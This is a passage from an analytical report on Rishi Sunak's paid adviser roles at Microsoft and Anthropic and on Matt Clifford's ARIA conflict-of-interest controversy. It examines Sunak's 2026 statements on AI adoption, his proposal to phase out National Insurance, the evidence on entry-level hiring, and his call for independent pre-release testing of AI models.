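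Matt Clifford's job was different because its purpose was to deal with governments. Clifford, an entrepreneur, had advised both Sunak and Starmer on AI and had written the Labour government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. At the start of September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, based in London and responsible for government affairs everywhere outside North America. The campaigner Jan Penfrat responded on social media, "Ah the beautiful revolving door" (Penfrat, 2026).

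At first Clifford also planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science, including AI. Anthropic said he would stay out of any ARIA business involving the company. It had agreed this with the agency and the business ministry, and ARIA's executives would keep control of procurement and programme spending, according to *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026). In her letter of 4 September to the AI minister, Onwurah called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from leaking.

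Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA on 7 September. He said he did not want his new job to "become a distraction" from the agency's work, according to Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, noted that Clifford presented the decision as his own. He also told Darling on X that nobody had asked him to resign. The two accounts are compatible, because he may have concluded after a week of criticism that he could not stay, even if nobody asked him to go.

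Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November, at the request of the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, while the government looked for a successor. Darling wrote that he would stay for six months, but the date Jones took from Clifford's own post makes it two months.

Darling objected that, under the original plan, Clifford would see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic had already bought at least four start-ups in 2026. The objection is strong, and a promise to stay out of "Anthropic-related" business does not fully address it, because the chair of a funding agency may learn about a company long before anyone knows Anthropic is interested in it.

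Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, asked why the department had let Clifford combine the two jobs. In the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he also asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior policy roles and large technology companies. Neither Byrne nor Onwurah mentioned Sunak in their letters, but Darling described him and Clifford as parts of an "arsenal" that Anthropic had assembled.

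Clifford's case is only partly comparable to Sunak's. Clifford's critics objected most to his holding a public post with inside information while Anthropic employed him, and Sunak held no such post. The hires show that Anthropic repeatedly chose people who had worked on AI policy or at the top of Sunak's government, but they don't show that those people obtained anything improper for the company.

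### The roles after the conditions ended

The time-limited conditions on Sunak's roles ended in early July 2026. TheyWorkForYou's comparison of successive editions of the MPs' register shows that the 13 July edition removed two old payments and added a pair of Wimbledon tickets, but left both adviser roles unchanged. The register records who pays an MP and roughly for how long, so it could not show whether Sunak had begun work that the conditions had previously ruled out.

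Sunak probably still held both roles in December 2026, though this is unconfirmed. UK Parliament's entries for the Microsoft and Anthropic jobs give no end date, but both one-year pay agreements ran out in the autumn. No successor to either agreement has been registered. This is weak evidence that he left, because he registered his first Anthropic pay 15 weeks after that agreement began and his Microsoft pay after ten months. A renewal would not produce another letter of advice either, because the two years in which he had to seek one are over.

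## What Sunak has said about AI since taking the roles

When Sunak announced the two jobs in October 2025, he wrote on LinkedIn that AI's effects would be "as profound as those of the industrial revolution" and that people would feel them sooner, according to Storyboard18's *Rishi Sunak appointed as Senior Adviser to Microsoft, Anthropic*. He made his main public statements on AI policy between February and June 2026.

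### Public trust and everyday AI

In February 2026 Sunak spoke several times at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, the fourth in the series he had started at Bletchley Park. He said that Indians were optimistic about AI while people in Western countries were anxious, and that closing this "confidence gap" was as much a task for policy as for technology, according to The Tribune's *Enormous optimism and trust in India* (2026). Eastern Eye's *India well positioned to lead AI adoption with deep talent pool* (2026) reported that he wanted governments to win people over with better healthcare and faster public services. In his keynote he described testing models before release as a way to build trust, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* (2026).

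His other theme was that a country can gain more from using a technology widely than from inventing it. Business Today's *India Overtakes UK" In AI Rankings* (2026) quoted him as saying the real race was "the race for everyday AI". In *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026), he later gave the example of printing, which began in Mainz but made the Dutch the leading publishers. He attributed their success to a lack of censorship laws and guilds, and to financial markets that let printers hedge against swings in paper prices.

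The argument about adoption makes sense for Britain, which is unlikely to outspend the US or China on building models. The argument about trust is weaker. A faster passport renewal might persuade people that AI is useful, but it would not reassure a graduate who fears AI will take the job they trained for. By April, Sunak himself was calling that fear justified.

### Twice the Industrial Revolution in half the time

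On 17 March Sunak joined a panel at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University where he is a visiting fellow. He said that, at a "conservative estimate", AI would have twice the impact of the Industrial Revolution in half the time (Hoover Institution, 2026). He repeated this later that month to small-business leaders at a Goldman Sachs event in Birmingham. In October he had said only that AI's impact would be as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution.

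Neither account of the talks includes a source for the estimate or the measure of impact Sunak used. If he meant income, the claim is modest. By common estimates, British income per head grew 0.3% to 0.5% a year between about 1760 and 1830. Twice the effect in half the time means four times that pace, or 1.2% to 2% a year, which is no faster than Britain grew in the late twentieth century. Sunak clearly had a larger upheaval in mind, but nobody can check the estimate without knowing what he was measuring.

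To support this, he told Elliott that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while the telephone took 50 years (in Delhi he had said 75). The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a telephone company had to run wires to every customer, while ChatGPT was a free website for people who were already online. It also measures how many people tried the product, not how much it changed their work.

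Sunak said in Birmingham that his work with the two companies had left him "even more convinced" of how much AI would change and how quickly, Ahmed reported. This is his clearest statement that the jobs affected his views. People inside AI companies are worth listening to because they see new models before the public does, but they also have products to sell.

His advice to the business leaders was more practical. In *Rishi Sunak tells CEOs to move fast on AI*, Ahmed (2026) reported that he told them to start from what the business needs rather than from the technology, try things on a small scale, and decide quickly. He warned that slow companies risked losing out in a "K-shaped" economy, in which those that adopt AI rise and the rest fall behind. According to the same article, the business department regularly contacted Sunak for advice, which suggests that the government initiated at least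 some of its dealings with him that spring.

At Hoover, Sunak had also called for more flexible retraining and cited his own government's reform of student finance to support study throughout life. Parliament legislated for the scheme in 2023, but the first courses it funds were not due to start until January 2027.

### The proposal to phase out National Insurance

Sunak's most specific proposal concerns National Insurance, a UK tax on earnings that employers and employees pay separately. In a March article for The Times, he argued that a company pays this tax as soon as it hires someone but pays no equivalent when it uses AI, according to City AM's *Sunak urges rethink on taxing jobs as AI begins to reshape hiring*. In April he went further, telling the BBC's Newsnight that the government should abolish National Insurance "over time" and raise the money from company profits, which he expected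 AI to increase, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is already squeezing jobs for young workers, warns Rishi Sunak*.

An employer pays 15% of each worker's earnings above £5,000 a year. On a salary of £30,000, that is £3,750 (15% of £25,000), so the worker costs £33,750 before pension contributions and other expenses. The worker also pays about £1,394, deducted from their wages. Sunak's argument about hiring costs concerns the employer's part, and it is unclear from press accounts whether he would also abolish the employee's.

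Employers already pay no National Insurance on earnings up to £50,270 for workers under 21 and apprentices under 25. Abolishing the tax would therefore not make it cheaper to hire a 19-year-old on £30,000. Most graduates are at least 21, so employers pay the full charge when they hire them for a first permanent job. If graduates are the main concern, raising the age limit to 25 would help them at a small fraction of the cost of abolition.

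Sunak's claim that AI carries no equivalent tax is mostly right. Progress' *Britain needs a new tax settlement for the age of AI* compared the 20% VAT, the UK's sales tax, that a company pays on an AI agent with an average tax of 31.4% on employing a person. But most businesses can reclaim the VAT they pay on supplies, so for them the gap is wider than in Progress' figures. Banks and insurers often cannot, so for them AI does carry a substantial tax.

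Even so, a £3,750 tax affects the choice between a worker and software only when their costs are close. If a company could replace a £30,000 employee with a £5,000 subscription, the subscription would still be far cheaper after National Insurance was abolished. The proposal would make more difference to jobs in which AI is still expensive or needs a lot of supervision.

Its biggest difficulty is the cost. Employer's National Insurance raises more than £100 billion a year, according to City AM. Corporation tax, the UK tax on company profits, raises a broadly similar amount, so replacing the employer's part alone would require roughly doubling revenue from profits. Freelance Informer's *Would a future Chancellor of the Exchequer ever scrap Employer's National Insurance?* questioned whether abolition was "even remotely possible". Sunak answers that the change would be gradual and that profits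 would grow. They may, but multinationals can often move profits abroad more easily than they can move staff.

City AM named Denmark and New Zealand as countries with low taxes on jobs. Both rely more on income or consumption taxes. Their examples show that a country can manage without a large payroll tax, but not that a tax on profits can replace one.

As chancellor, Sunak raised National Insurance for employers and employees in 2022, which the next government reversed within months, and announced an increase in corporation tax from 19% to 25%. As prime minister, he cut the main employee rate of National Insurance from 12% to 8%. His interest in lowering taxes on work therefore predates his jobs at the AI companies, though his argument that AI makes this necessary is newer.

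The proposal would make workers cheaper relative to the AI products that Microsoft and Anthropic sell, and it would raise the tax on whatever profits the companies report in Britain. But they would also save National Insurance on their British staff, so a company with little taxable profit in the UK could gain overall. Ministers have rejected an alternative, a levy on businesses that replace workers with AI, which would reduce demand for AI much more directly.

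### Is AI reducing entry-level hiring?

Sunak's own evidence came from private conversations with chief executives, who had told him that "flat is the new up", meaning that they expected to grow without adding many staff. He said this was making it harder for young people to find work in law, accountancy and the creative industries. But the executives were mainly describing plans for their total workforce, and companies that stop adding staff often still hire young people to replace those who leave.

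Published research supports part of his claim. City AM reported that Anthropic had found no clear rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI since generative AI tools appeared, but that fewer people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in them. At the Hoover event, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson described falling employment among entry-level workers in fields such as software engineering and remote customer service. He also cited a call centre study in which AI raised productivity by 14% on average and helped the youngest and weakest performers most. AI can therefore make junior staff more useful and still give employers a reason to hire fewer of them.

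British evidence is harder to interpret. Online job adverts have fallen by 38% since spring 2022 in occupations highly exposed to AI and by 21% in the least exposed, according to McKinsey's *Not yet productive, already disruptive*. The gap suggests AI has had some effect. But McKinsey's starting point is about six months before ChatGPT's release, when employers were hiring heavily after the pandemic, and the 21% fall shows that much of the decline has other causes. In its *Youth Employment Index 2025*, PwC found that young people accounted for more than half of the rise in unemployment since mid-2022, but judged it too early to blame AI.

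National Insurance is itself one of the other causes. In April 2025 the Labour government raised the employer rate from 13.8% to 15% and lowered the threshold from £9,100 to £5,000, which added about £866 to the cost of employing someone on £30,000. The increase supports Sunak's view that the tax discourages hiring, but also makes it harder to tell how much of the slowdown is due to AI.

On balance, he was right that graduates entering professions exposed to AI have reason to worry, but the evidence does not show that AI is the main reason young people in general are struggling to find work. The evidence is also somewhat at odds with his claim in the Times that people are "far more likely" to lose a job to someone using AI than to AI itself. If companies stop creating junior posts, learning to use AI helps an applicant compete for the remaining jobs but does not increase their number.

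In an interview with Elliott that was online by 22 June, Sunak had become less confident that new jobs would arrive in time. He said AI was spreading so quickly, and across so many occupations at once, that people might lose their jobs before new ones appeared and have no unaffected occupation to move into. He also said he wished that as prime minister he had "spoken to the country more about the change that is coming".

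### Testing and rules

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company did not release it to the public. Sunak told the BBC that concerns about Mythos showed "we shouldn't rely on companies to mark their own homework". He praised Anthropic for letting the AI Security Institute be the first to test the model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported more narrowly that the institute was the only government body outside the US with access. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. They showed that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

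Sunak first used the homework phrase, and set out the view behind it, in his October 2023 speech. The Mythos test is good evidence that the institute he founded can do useful work quickly. But the test took place only because Anthropic agreed to it, so Britain was still relying on the company's cooperation.

Sunak addressed that gap in May, in a conversation with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, for the company's podcast, Tools and Weapons. In the episode, *AI's Mythos Moment*, released on 1 June, he said the "bare minimum" was to set a threshold and have every developer above it submit its models to a credible, independent expert body, preferably one linked to government. He said "we probably can't just have an ad hoc approach to this anymore". Officials still had to settle who the rules would cover, who would get access to a restricted model and who would decide.

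This is a change from 2023, when he left testing to voluntary agreements. It is less clear that he now wants a law. He spoke of "guidelines, guardrails" and a framework that could change with the technology, and he recalled with approval that his government had passed no new AI law. He also criticised the EU's AI Act as long and top-down. In March he had praised Britain and India for a "pro-innovation" approach unlike that of the EU or the US, according to New Kerala's *Sunak* (2026). His position would be tested if a developer refused to submit a model, and he did not say what should happen to that developer.

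The change does not put Sunak at odds with the companies that pay him. Smith argued on the podcast that an approach based on goodwill and one government's persuasion would not last. Anthropic already gives its models to the institute, so a rule requiring this would be less of a burden for it than for a rival that does not. Sunak acknowledged the apparent conflict of interest when he praised Anthropic's handling of Mythos, saying, "I'm an advisor at Anthropic and I would say this, wouldn't I?" Elliott's claim that Sunak was "paid to keep the regulators at bay" went too far, because his agreed role was to advise on strategy and mandatory testing would give regulators more to do.

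Sunak also hoped that national institutes would accept each other's results, so that developers would not have to repeat the same tests in every country. This would save companies money and free up scarce experts. But it would require institutes that can declare a model acceptable, and Sunak stressed that the British one was a technical body and "not a regulator". If an institute only reports what a model can do, each government must still decide whether the risk is tolerable, and governments may well disagree.

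Sunak said some people had weakened support for AI safety by widening its focus from national security to social issues, and that the UK had not done this. But the remit he gave the institute in 2023 included bias and misinformation. On the podcast he talked mostly about cyber-attacks, particularly by hostile states, and did not mention the risk of losing control of AI, which he had warned about in 2023.

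Sunak was more worried than before about depending on American technology. He told Smith that European governments trusted companies such as Microsoft but could not be sure how Washington would behave. He thought full independence was unrealistic for any country except perhaps the US and China, and advised medium-sized countries to make themselves "indispensable" in part of the supply chain. That conclusion suits American suppliers, but he did not play down the risk of relying on them. Eleven days after the episode came out, the US order on Anthropic's models cut off users in Britain.

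In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, to back a bill banning the development of superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The government said the bill was not the right approach. On 1 December, Khan (2026) reported in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that Burnham had adopted independent verification as one of four principles for AI but had not committed to a new law. Sunak is not among the signatories Stan named, and no comment from him on the letter or the proposed ban has been found.
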